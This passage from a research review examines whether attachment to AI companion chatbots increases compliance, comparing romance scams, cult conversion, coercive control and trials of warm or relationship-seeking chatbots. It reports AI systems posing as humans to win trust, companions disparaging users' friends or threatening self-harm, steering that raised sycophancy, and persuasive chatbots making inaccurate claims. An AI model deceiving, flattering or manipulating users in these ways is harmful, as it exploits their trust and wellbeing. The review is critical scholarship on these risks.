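Other features of the study probably made participants more willing to comply with either partner. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants may have seen installing an app as another study task. The researchers required daily contact, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Some of the 10 people who withdrew did so because they lacked time or interest, so those who remained probably enjoyed chatting more than most people. Installing a free app also takes little effort and no money, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings.

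It is also unclear how completely the AI fooled people. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible because some participants had voiced suspicions during the week and then dropped them. But others may have half-known all along, which would make the study closer to a test of a companion app than it appears.

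The experiment's most serious gap as a test of whether a bond raises compliance is that no stranger made the same request. Perhaps 18% of people would install a puzzle app for anyone who asked politely. The researchers also compare trust and compliance only between the two partners, and don't report whether the participants who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app. The experiment is good evidence that an AI posing as a person can win trust within a week, but only weak evidence that this trust led participants to install the app.

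### How far the comparison with companion apps goes

Companion apps share several features with these scams. Their users often talk to the same character every day, and the character takes up their interests and remembers what they confide. Any request for money can wait until the user is fond of the character. As in the compounds, somebody else controls the character and can change what it asks for without the user noticing. The app's operator doesn't have to search for lonely people, because many of them will download it on their own.

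In both cases, the messages that build the bond also look harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial moderation tools on 250 AI-written conversations that imitated the first two stages of romance-baiting. Although one tool caught almost all the tax scams in a comparison set, none correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations. The few messages they flagged were innocent, such as an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness. A regulator reading a companion app's messages one at a time would have the same difficulty, because a kind message looks the same whether or not the company plans to profit from it.

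The comparison is much weaker for what users believe. Whitty found that most victims were "chasing the relationship" and paid because they expected to meet the person they loved. Some bought a plane ticket for a partner who then claimed to have had an accident on the way to the airport, which made the meeting seem close enough to justify one more payment. People who know that their companion is software won't expect to meet it in person or believe that it needs an operation. They already have the relationship on offer, so a company has to make money by improving it or by threatening to take part of it away. Still, the victims who went back after the police had told them the truth suggest that a clear label, such as disclosure laws require, might not end a bond's influence. But many of those victims may have hoped that the scammer's love was real after all, and companion users have less reason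 to hope for that.

Romance scammers and companion companies also have different incentives. A scammer tries to take everything the victim has and then disappears. A companion company is normally a lawful business with a public name, and its customers can cancel, demand refunds, complain to regulators or sue. If it depends on subscriptions, it also has a reason not to ruin its customers. Any exploitation is therefore more likely to consist of many small purchases and longer conversations, which would not appear in the FBI's figures.

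Researchers could make the seven-day experiment more like using a companion app by telling participants from the start which partner is the AI. They could also have an unfamiliar chatbot make the same request. If participants then complied more with the AI they knew, mistaking it for a human could not be the reason.

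## What cult recruitment and coercive control show about influence through a bond

Romance scams are hard to interpret because the scammers lie. Lies matter less in religious groups that take over their members' lives and in relationships with abusive partners. A recruit who moves into a commune, for example, has met the people who live there. But these cases involve pressures that no chatbot can apply, such as violence, and it is hard to separate the effects of these pressures from the effect of the bond.

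A high-control group, which most people would call a cult, regulates much of its members' lives, sometimes including where they live and whom they marry. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes how people came to use the word "cult" for very different groups after Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where Jim Jones and over 900 followers died in 1978. Jonestown is a poor guide to what a bond can do, because devotion alone doesn't explain the deaths. Several followers were shot as they tried to escape into the jungle, and nearly 300 of the dead were under 17.

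### How a small church won its converts

A much smaller group offers better evidence. For *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark observed a sect on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. The sect, whose name they disguised, was Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose members later became known as Moonies. By mid-1963 it had 21 converts, and the two sociologists had full information on 15 of them.

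"Becoming a World-Saver", a 1965 paper by John Lofland and Rodney Stark, proposed seven conditions for conversion. Four concern the person's life up to the first meeting: long-standing frustration, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, an unsuccessful search among other churches, and a turning point such as a failed exam or a move to a new town. The other three concern relationships. The person forms a bond with a member, has no outside ties strong enough to hold them back, and then spends time with members every day.

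Affection usually came before belief. One early convert said she "could not agree with the message intellectually" when she moved into the founder's home to enjoy his company. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." By the late 1970s the church had turned this into a routine. The Spectator's 1984 review of Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* says members never left weekend guests alone and showered them with compliments. In San Francisco Barker received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

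The group rarely had to cut people off from their friends, because most converts had nobody nearby who was close enough to object. Those who did were torn. One newly married student grew attached to two members and began to accept their teaching, but his wife felt embarrassed at the meetings. His bond with her was stronger, so one night he told the group in tears that he was leaving, although he still thought its message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it.

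Commitment grew in stages. Some people said they believed but did nothing about it until they lived alongside committed members. One woman resisted for 11 months before giving up her flat and moving in with them. Two months later, she had gone from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she eventually returned to Germany as a missionary. Converts paid their wages into a common fund, so anyone who left stood to lose a home, an income and most of their friends. Discussing leaving was also risky because members might feel obliged to report each other's doubts to the leaders, as Barker found when she lived among them (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011).

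The model fits all the cases partly because Lofland and Stark built it from those cases. According to Breschel, Lofland later said the model was never meant to apply to other movements. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested it on American converts to a Buddhist movement and found little support for it as a whole. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies and rejected several of the model's conditions, but made exceptions for bonds with members and intensive contact with them.

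That supports the idea that bonds change what people do, but doesn't prove it. Almost anyone who joins a close-knit group will have made friends in it, whatever drew them there. A useful test would compare those who joined with people who made friends in the group but stayed out. Lofland and Stark mention quite a few attractions to members that never led to conversion.

### Barker's figures and the dispute over brainwashing

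Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's review, 4% of those who attended were still full-time members after two years. Barker notes that an American psychologist got very similar results with 104 potential recruits.

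These figures count against the then-popular theory that cults "brainwashed" people with techniques nobody could resist. Its supporters were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, who generally drew on the psychiatrist Robert Lifton's 1961 book about "thought reform" in Communist China. Lifton listed eight features of such programmes, which do not include affection but do include control over what people hear and whom they talk to, compulsory confession, and stock phrases that reduce a complicated problem to a slogan.

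Most sociologists rejected the brainwashing theory. Barker pointed out in a 1986 review that its supporters seldom studied current members. They relied on former ones, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had kidnapped and held until they renounced the faith. Deprogrammed members described the groups much more harshly than those who had left on their own. Psychological tests also gave little support to the idea that converts were unusually weak.

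Barker's opponents accused her of being an apologist for cults. A member of the church had suggested the study, and it depended on the church's cooperation, although she insisted on independent funding and a full membership list from which to draw a random sample. Sympathy for the church does not easily explain her count of who joined and who left, since it showed that the missionaries had a low success rate.

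The same figures can still support a more modest worry, because forty people in a thousand is a lot if each gives up a career to sell flowers on the street and agrees to marry a stranger. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes going undercover to a three-day workshop in California. She found none of the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but was struck by how strongly the group's subtle socialising influenced her. Barker's data cannot show how many of the forty would have joined another demanding group if they had missed the workshop, but Lofland and Stark's account of restless seekers at a turning point suggests that some would have.

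So the workshops had little lasting effect on most people and may have had a very large one on a few. A trial of a chatbot could miss a similar pattern. If a companion strongly influenced 4% of its users, a trial that assigned it to 100 people would include about four such people, and the group's average result could easily look like no effect.

The figures also make it doubtful that a bond holds people indefinitely. In later research, Barker found that a large majority of the first group of children born and raised in the church had left. The sociologist Janja Lalich, a former member of a radical political group, takes a position between the two camps. Her idea of "bounded choice" is that members make their own decisions, but their commitment has narrowed the options they can take seriously.

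### Coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of domination within a relationship, rather than a single assault. The sociologist Evan Stark (not the Stark who studied the Moonies) did much to establish the term. According to Elezaj's (2021) summary, his 2007 book *Coercive Control* describes how abusive partners combine repeated physical abuse with intimidation, isolation and control. He saw the main harm as a loss of liberty, and considered what men stop women from doing for themselves as well as what men do to them.

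Coercive control can be a crime under English law even without violence. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence to repeatedly or continuously control or coerce someone to whom one is "personally connected", such as a spouse, a relative or a present or former intimate partner. The behaviour must have a serious effect, meaning that the victim either fears violence on at least two occasions or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. It is an offence only if the offender knows or ought to know that the behaviour has this effect. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Because the offender must be a person with such a connection to the victim, a companion app presumably could not commit the offence.

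The guidance for police and prosecutors describes in more detail how the control works:

- *Isolation.* The abuser criticises the victim's friends, intercepts messages or keeps relatives away.
- *Monitoring.* The UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023) lists checking a partner's phone, tracking their location and making them account for their time.
- *Intermittent kindness.* The CPS's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, which advises the Crown Prosecution Service's lawyers, mentions gifts as rewards for "good behaviour". Jacques (2023), in *CPS includes ‘love-bombing’ in prosecution guidance on stalking or controlling behaviours*, reports that the service also warns of occasional loving acts, such as sending flowers, that confuse the victim.
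- *Dependence.* The abuser controls money, medicine or transport. In one of the government's case studies, a man took his partner's wheelchair to work with him as a punishment.

Couples often make decisions for each other, so prosecutors need a way to distinguish abuse from ordinary decision-making. The Crown Prosecution Service quotes a police standard that recognises abuse when the dominant partner's decisions become rules and the victim faces consequences for breaking them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the consequences followed, because the fear of them can be just as powerful. They must look at the whole pattern, since each act may seem innocent by itself.

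Coercive control clearly produces compliance, but how much of it comes from attachment is much less clear. A woman who gives in to her husband and stops seeing her friends may love him, fear him or need his income, and often all three are true. The law has no reason to separate these motives, but anyone who wants to apply the evidence to a chatbot needs to separate attachment from the other two.

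### Traumatic bonding

Traumatic bonding theory holds that abuse can strengthen a bond. It says people become strongly attached to someone who has much more power than they do and who mistreats them intermittently, with kindness in between. The relief when the cruelty stops makes them value the kindness more.

Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested this with interviews and questionnaires given to 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence, and assessed the women again six months later. Women who had experienced more extreme intermittent mistreatment and larger differences in power tended to feel more attached to their former partner. They also tended to have more trauma symptoms and lower self-esteem, and the three outcomes were related to one another.

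The second assessment makes the study more useful than a single survey because it shows that the attachment was not just a reaction to the first weeks apart. But all the women had left their partners, so the sample excludes those who stayed out of attachment or fear. The women also described the abuse after leaving, when continuing distress could have affected their memories of it. Some other difference between the relationships may explain the correlation. *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that researchers have not studied victims' lingering affection rigorously enough for definitive findings. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that no explanation of such bonds is widely accepted.

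Dutton and Painter also measured only attachment, not whether it led the women to do more of what their partners wanted.

A more recent study suggests how abusers may use what their partners confide in them. All the women in the study had suffered childhood trauma, and many described intense affection at the start of the relationship. The researcher, Dr Lesiak, told Columbia Gorge News that the men talked about their own painful childhoods to draw out the women's histories, and later exploited what they had learned. A chatbot can easily draw out confidences in a similar way, by inventing a past or claiming feelings so that the user will confide in return.

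### What companion chatbots share with these cases

The table compares typical cases. Not every group or abusive partner has every feature.

| Feature | High-control group | Abusive partner | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense affection early on | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Knowledge of private matters | From confession and informers | From confidences and monitoring | From remembered conversations |
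| Power over outside ties | Shared housing, pressure from members | Can physically block contact | Can only discourage them |
| Physical threat | Sometimes | Often | None |
| Control of money | Often pools income | Often | None beyond what the user pays |
| Group of peers | Yes | No | None in the conversation |
| Availability | High for those who live together | Limited by sleep and work | Constant |
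| People influenced at once | A few per recruiter | One household | Potentially millions |
| Cost of leaving | Home, income, friends | Danger, money, children | Loss of the companion and its memories |

A chatbot's influence is seriously limited because it has no force, money or household of believers to draw on. It has to rely on what it says, and the user can close the app. The lack of peers may matter most for changing a user's beliefs, because Lofland and Stark's converts supported one another whenever someone's faith wavered. Some users find other enthusiasts in online forums, but the chatbot does not control who posts there.

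Companion apps can reach far more people than a sect can. Lofland and Stark thought the sect's only real advantage over its rivals was that it was available to make its pitch and form bonds. A companion app is available at any hour to everyone who has installed it. In the 1970s the Unification Church had fewer than 150 members in Britain after years of effort, partly because each recruit took up so many hours of other people's time. If an app with 20 million monthly users had a comparable hold on 4% of them, that would be 800,000 people. There is no reason to expect the same percentage, but even a far smaller one would be a lot of people.

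### What would make the comparison more than an analogy

To show that a chatbot isolates its users, researchers would need evidence that it discouraged other relationships and that users then withdrew from them. A survey showing that heavy users have few friends would not be enough, because those users may already have had few friends, just as most of the Moonies' converts had few close ties before they met the group. Diaries and chat logs can at least show whether the discouragement came before the withdrawal. Some of them record companions disparaging users' friends or threatening self-harm.

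A chatbot would be showing intermittent kindness if its warmth depended on the user's obedience. Researchers could test for this by comparing its replies after a user agrees to something with its replies after a refusal. A companion that is equally affectionate whatever the user does may be habit-forming, but it lacks the alternation of cruelty and kindness that traumatic bonding theory is based on. If a companion occasionally turned cold after a software update, users might be upset, but its warmth would still not be a reward for compliance.

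Rising commitment would appear as requests that grow each time the user agrees, for instance from a longer chat to a purchase to a cancelled evening with friends. A penalty for leaving would have to be more than the loss of something enjoyable. Threats would qualify, and so might a company's refusal to let departing users keep copies of years of conversations.

This pressure matters mainly if it changes what users do. The English offence of coercive control sets a sensible standard because it requires an effect on someone's daily life as well as certain conduct by the other party. For chatbots, the equivalent evidence would be users giving up friends, money or plans they would otherwise have kept, and doing so more often as the bond deepens. Researchers would also need to follow Barker's method and start with everyone who installed the app in a given month, including people who deleted it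 the next day. Studies that begin with users who report harm have the same weakness as theories of brainwashing that relied on former members.

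## Short experiments on whether warmth and rapport make a chatbot more persuasive

Researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less friendly version of a chatbot, which they can't do with cults or abusive partners. Both versions can make the same case to similar people, which removes most of the doubts about the accounts of victims and converts. Nearly all these experiments end within half an hour, though, so they can test warmth (friendly and caring language) and sometimes rapport, but not attachment.

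### Laura, an early exercise adviser

*Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005) describes one of the earliest and longest careful tests. The trial, from late 2002, used a "relational agent", a program designed to build a relationship with its user. An animated adviser named Laura talked to people on their home computers almost every day for 30 days and encouraged them to walk more. Laura spoke aloud, and users mostly answered by choosing from a menu.

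Of the 101 people who started, 91 completed the first week. Thirty-three of them used a relational version of Laura, 27 used a non-relational version, and 31 received the same exercise programme through web forms, without Laura. Both versions set goals, praised progress and suggested ways around obstacles. The relational version also made small talk, expressed sympathy when users felt unwell, joked about not having a mouth, and asked users how they and Laura were getting on.

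The relational behaviour did create a bond. On day 27, users of the relational version rated their bond with Laura at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for the other version (one-sided p = 0.014). On the last day, users could choose between a plain "Bye" and a farewell that said they would miss Laura. In the relational group, 69% chose the sentimental farewell, compared with 35% of the non-relational group. Three people, all from the relational group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

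But they didn't walk more. In the last nine days, the relational group averaged 9,523 steps a day, the non-relational group 10,435 and the group without Laura 9,052. None of the differences was statistically significant. Judging by the spread of the results, the relational behaviour could plausibly have raised the daily count by as much as about 900 steps or lowered it by as much as about 2,700. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

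The researchers had several explanations. The trial was small, and many participants were already fairly active. The relational version strengthened only the emotional part of what therapists call the working alliance, not the user's agreement with Laura about goals and tasks. Most of the users they interviewed also found the script repetitive at some point, and one had been eager to do whatever Laura asked until the replies became predictable. A modern language model would be less repetitive, so the result may not apply to today's companions. Even so, the trial is a clear case of people becoming fond of a program without following its advice any more closely than people who were less fond of it.

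### Small talk with a fellow listener

Later researchers mostly studied single conversations. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites work by Lucas and colleagues as showing that small talk and self-disclosure, in which a machine tells the user something about itself, build rapport that can help with persuasion. The paper also cites weaker evidence of social influence. In one version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which test whether people will go along with a group's wrong answer, people did not significantly conform to robots that merely stated their opinions. A study with a different set-up found that people did conform.

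In their own experiment, Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdworking site, and a chatbot tried to persuade each of them to eat better. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot named Yuu took part as another target of persuasion. Two of these groups began with a five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning, in which Yuu talked about itself, expressed sympathy and asked questions. In all three groups, Yuu first expressed scepticism about the dietary advice. It switched to agreeing in the third turn in two of the three groups and remained sceptical throughout in the other.

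When Yuu came to agree with the first chatbot, people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand changed their attitudes by 0.425 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't (p < 0.01). Chatting with Yuu had no detectable effect on how persuasive they found the first chatbot. A study that measures only how persuasive a chatbot seems could therefore miss the effect of rapport on people's attitudes.

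This is the best evidence from these short experiments that rapport helps, but it is weaker than it looks. The differences between groups imply that a friendly Yuu who came round produced only about 0.27 points more attitude change than having no Yuu, a difference that was not significant. Without the preliminary chat, the same Yuu produced slightly less change than no Yuu. The rapport may mainly have made up for the persuasion lost by adding a sceptic to the conversation. The preliminary chat also gave people five extra turns to think about their habits, and no group had an equally long chat with an unfriendly Yuu.

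When Yuu stayed unconvinced, people's attitudes changed by 0.358 points less than with the persuader alone. It is unclear whether Yuu's friendliness helped turn them against the persuader's good advice, because everyone in that group had chatted with Yuu first and any sceptic might have had the same effect. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that met an unconvinced Yuu without the chat.

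### A warm assistant that disagrees with experts

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth more directly. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city called Harborview that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

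Every participant's assistant drew on the same prewritten arguments. The warm version added greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. The tailored version said it would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field. The researchers tested every combination of the two. The table shows how far average confidence in the experts fell, so a higher number means a more persuasive assistant.

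| | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Warm tone | 4.0 points | 8.2 points |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding warmth to it reduced persuasion by about 7.7 points after adjustment for differences between participants (p = 0.022), and adding tailoring reduced it by about as much. When the assistant was already tailored, warmth seemed to increase persuasion by about 4 points, but this increase was not significant on its own (p = 0.235). The effect of warmth did depend significantly on tailoring (p = 0.014). Combining the two recovered most of the persuasion lost by adding either one alone, but there is no sign that the combination was more persuasive than the plain assistant.

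Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one. They also suggest that praise and tailoring, used separately, may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. These are guesses, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether the assistant seemed manipulative. A single experiment with about 100 people per group is weak evidence for such a complicated pattern, and I would want to see it repeated before building a theory on it.

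The assistant clearly influenced people's decisions, but its warmth made little difference. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, whether the assistant was warm or neutral. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. With about 150 people in each of the warm and neutral groups, a true difference of up to 11 or 12 percentage points between them could have gone undetected.

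Participants' trust ratings are consistent with this finding. Those who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased lost more confidence in the experts. After the researchers controlled for this kind of trust, participants who felt secure and comfortable relying on the assistant lost less. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so it may be a result of being persuaded rather than a cause.

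Other tests of a sociable manner have also found weak effects. In *Knowledge is power?* (2026), Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues had 113 people divide resources among options, such as six hours of exercise among three training plans. A chatbot then argued for the option each person had favoured least. Giving the chatbot an outgoing, expressive and assertive personality did not significantly change how far people moved towards its suggestion, though the researchers attribute this to a weak manipulation or too few participants. In earlier work that Yazan and colleagues describe, warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answers mainly when they were uncertain. Another study they cite found that people who thought a fundraising chatbot was warm donated more, but generous people may have been more inclined to rate it as warm.

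A chatbot's record of being useful may matter more than its charm. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders that had been helpful earlier were more successful than those with a mixed record (p < 0.001), while a helpful record made no detectable difference for human persuaders (p = 0.50). This complicates any study of companions, because someone who follows the advice of a companion they have had for a year may do so out of affection or because its advice has usually been good.

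### Facts against friendliness

Research on political persuasion offers a rival explanation of what makes chatbots influential. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. They randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade, and measured how far participants' opinions moved on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with those of people who had no such conversation.

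A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points. One told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, the most of the eight instructions tested. The strategy closest to building a relationship was deep canvassing, which the preprint describes as drawing out and listening to the other person's views before offering arguments. It did significantly worse than the basic instruction, as did appealing to the listener's own moral values. Telling personal stories was less persuasive than supplying facts.

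Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Tailoring the conversation to the user added only 0.43 points, which Yazan and colleagues treat as no benefit.

Deep canvassing may have done badly for reasons that have little to do with rapport. In a nine-minute conversation, time spent listening leaves less time for arguments. Human canvassers have changed minds lastingly through extended conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such strategies may work less well only when an AI uses them, perhaps because people think it lacks empathy. A companion that has already listened for months can start arguing straight away, so it doesn't face the same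 trade-off between listening and arguing.

The study also doesn't rule out an effect of rapport. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A conversation lets the model answer objections and supply more facts, but it also lets people warm to the model, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

If rapport were the main source of influence, skilled humans should be more persuasive than software. Until recently the evidence was inconclusive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence of an overall difference between the two. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then ran a much tougher test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Nearly 7,000 people held text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which.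 The first three of the four experiments covered British policy questions, and in these the AI was instructed to supply information.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

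The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions, using a tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write messages of roughly human length at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups in the first two experiments, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

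This is strong evidence that information matters, but slowing the AI did more than reduce the number of facts it gave. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense that it understood them fell by about 7. Some of the drop in persuasion could therefore have come from reduced rapport. The debaters also made only about five claims per conversation, even after coaching, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made 12. Something besides the number of claims must have helped them, perhaps rapport or a better choice of arguments.

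Rapport is not an especially promising candidate, though. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to listening when the facts did not support their side, but a large benefit from listening should still have shown up.

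The last experiment measured behaviour. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something neutral. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, but people also found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so facts and friendliness may both have contributed. The advantage of facts may not extend to every kind of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by the same group, found that dense information worked less well in experiments on political action.

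### Why a friendly tone is a poor substitute for a companion

These experiments mainly test the idea that people are more easily persuaded by someone they like or quickly come to trust. Dependence, commitment and isolation take time to develop. If emojis fail to make an assistant more persuasive, that is evidence against liking as an explanation, but we learn almost nothing about dependence. Users talked to Laura for a month, but Laura only gave them advice about exercise and never suggested that it would be hurt or leave if they ignored it. Trials lasting weeks with modern chatbots are closer to how people use AI companions.

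When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation with a political chatbot will therefore have little lasting effect. A companion can return to the subject the next evening, though nobody yet knows whether that would maintain the effect.

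The participants also differed from companion users. Most were paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot that the researchers had chosen, whereas companion users pick a character they like and keep using it only if they enjoy its company. People who respond strongly to warmth are probably more common among companion users. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than a trusted friend. Their study doesn't show how persuasive an AI is when the user already sees it as a trusted friend.

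Warmth may even have opposite effects in short experiments and in companion relationships. An unfamiliar assistant that praises a question and immediately argues against the experts resembles a salesperson. A companion has usually been kind for months before it recommends anything, so its kindness is harder to recognise as a tactic, as with the romance scammer who waited more than a year to ask for money. Researchers could test this cheaply by having the same chatbot act friendly and then make its request either that day or the following week.

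The warm and neutral chatbots also differed little in warmth. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment rated the neutral assistants' warmth at 4.5 out of 7 and the warm ones' at 5.4. Language models are friendly by default, so even the neutral assistants scored above the middle of the scale. A cold chatbot might have been less persuasive than either.

Finally, comparing the persuasive effects of facts and friendliness makes sense only when there are facts to offer. A persuader can cite many facts about a flood budget or a tax policy. When a companion asks its user to stay a little longer or to see less of a friend, it can make few checkable claims and must rely on the user's feelings toward it. Experiments on policy questions are least informative about requests like these.

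## Trials lasting weeks: attachment, reliance and following advice

Feelings strong enough to support such requests take time to develop, so trials in which people talk to the same chatbot for days or weeks are more informative. The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues is especially useful because the researchers randomly varied how hard each participant's chatbot tried to form a relationship.

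### Five doses of relationship-seeking

Relationship-seeking AI acts as if it wants a social bond. In this trial, it joked, showed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences, gradually revealed more about itself and acted as if it cared about the user. The researchers produced this behaviour with a steering vector rather than written instructions, because a participant can undo written instructions by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool.

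A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. This changes the activations from *h* to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the change. To find *v*, the team assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Software then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more probable.

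The trial used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved normally at 0, and was most sociable at 1. In simulated attempts to talk models out of their assigned style, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points.

The more strongly the researchers steered the model towards relationships, the more sycophantic it became, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants with a more sociable chatbot therefore also had a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two traits.

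About 400 people received each dose. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to emotional topics, such as health and relationships, and the other half to British policy debates. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. Of those who began the daily conversations, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between versions. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

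### What four weeks did to attachment

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones. Every scale runs from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Relationship-seeking versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
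| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | +0.2 (not significant) |

This is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause some signs of attachment, which a survey of existing users can't show. But the comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, and the team estimates that the typical model released in 2025 has a λ of about 0.28, which is closer to the sociable end than the cold one. So making an ordinary assistant more sociable would probably change people's feelings less than the table suggests.

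Engagement, attachment, perceived friendship and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate dose, λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off.

People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions faded. In the first session they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Separation distress, however, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid daily task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the task may explain part of the general rise, but not the difference between versions.

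The researchers also looked at each person's own trend. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more, meaning that their separation distress rose, while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed it for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one for every 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version to policy debates with a cold one. The overall 23% is less meaningful than these differences, because distress was rising on average anyway and the researchers counted any rise in distress or fall in liking, however small.

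As a behavioural measure of attachment, participants could choose at the end of the study to leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session. The goodbyes are weaker evidence of attachment than the ratings for two reasons. The relationship-seeking versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes on average than the cold ones, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to a month or a single session.

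### Reliance on the AI

The effect on reliance, 2.7 points, is one of the smallest in the table but matters most for the question of influence. It was only just significant (p = 0.042). The reliance score combines participants' agreement with two statements, one that they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and the other that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second concerns following advice, and someone could agree with it after merely repeating a fact from the AI.

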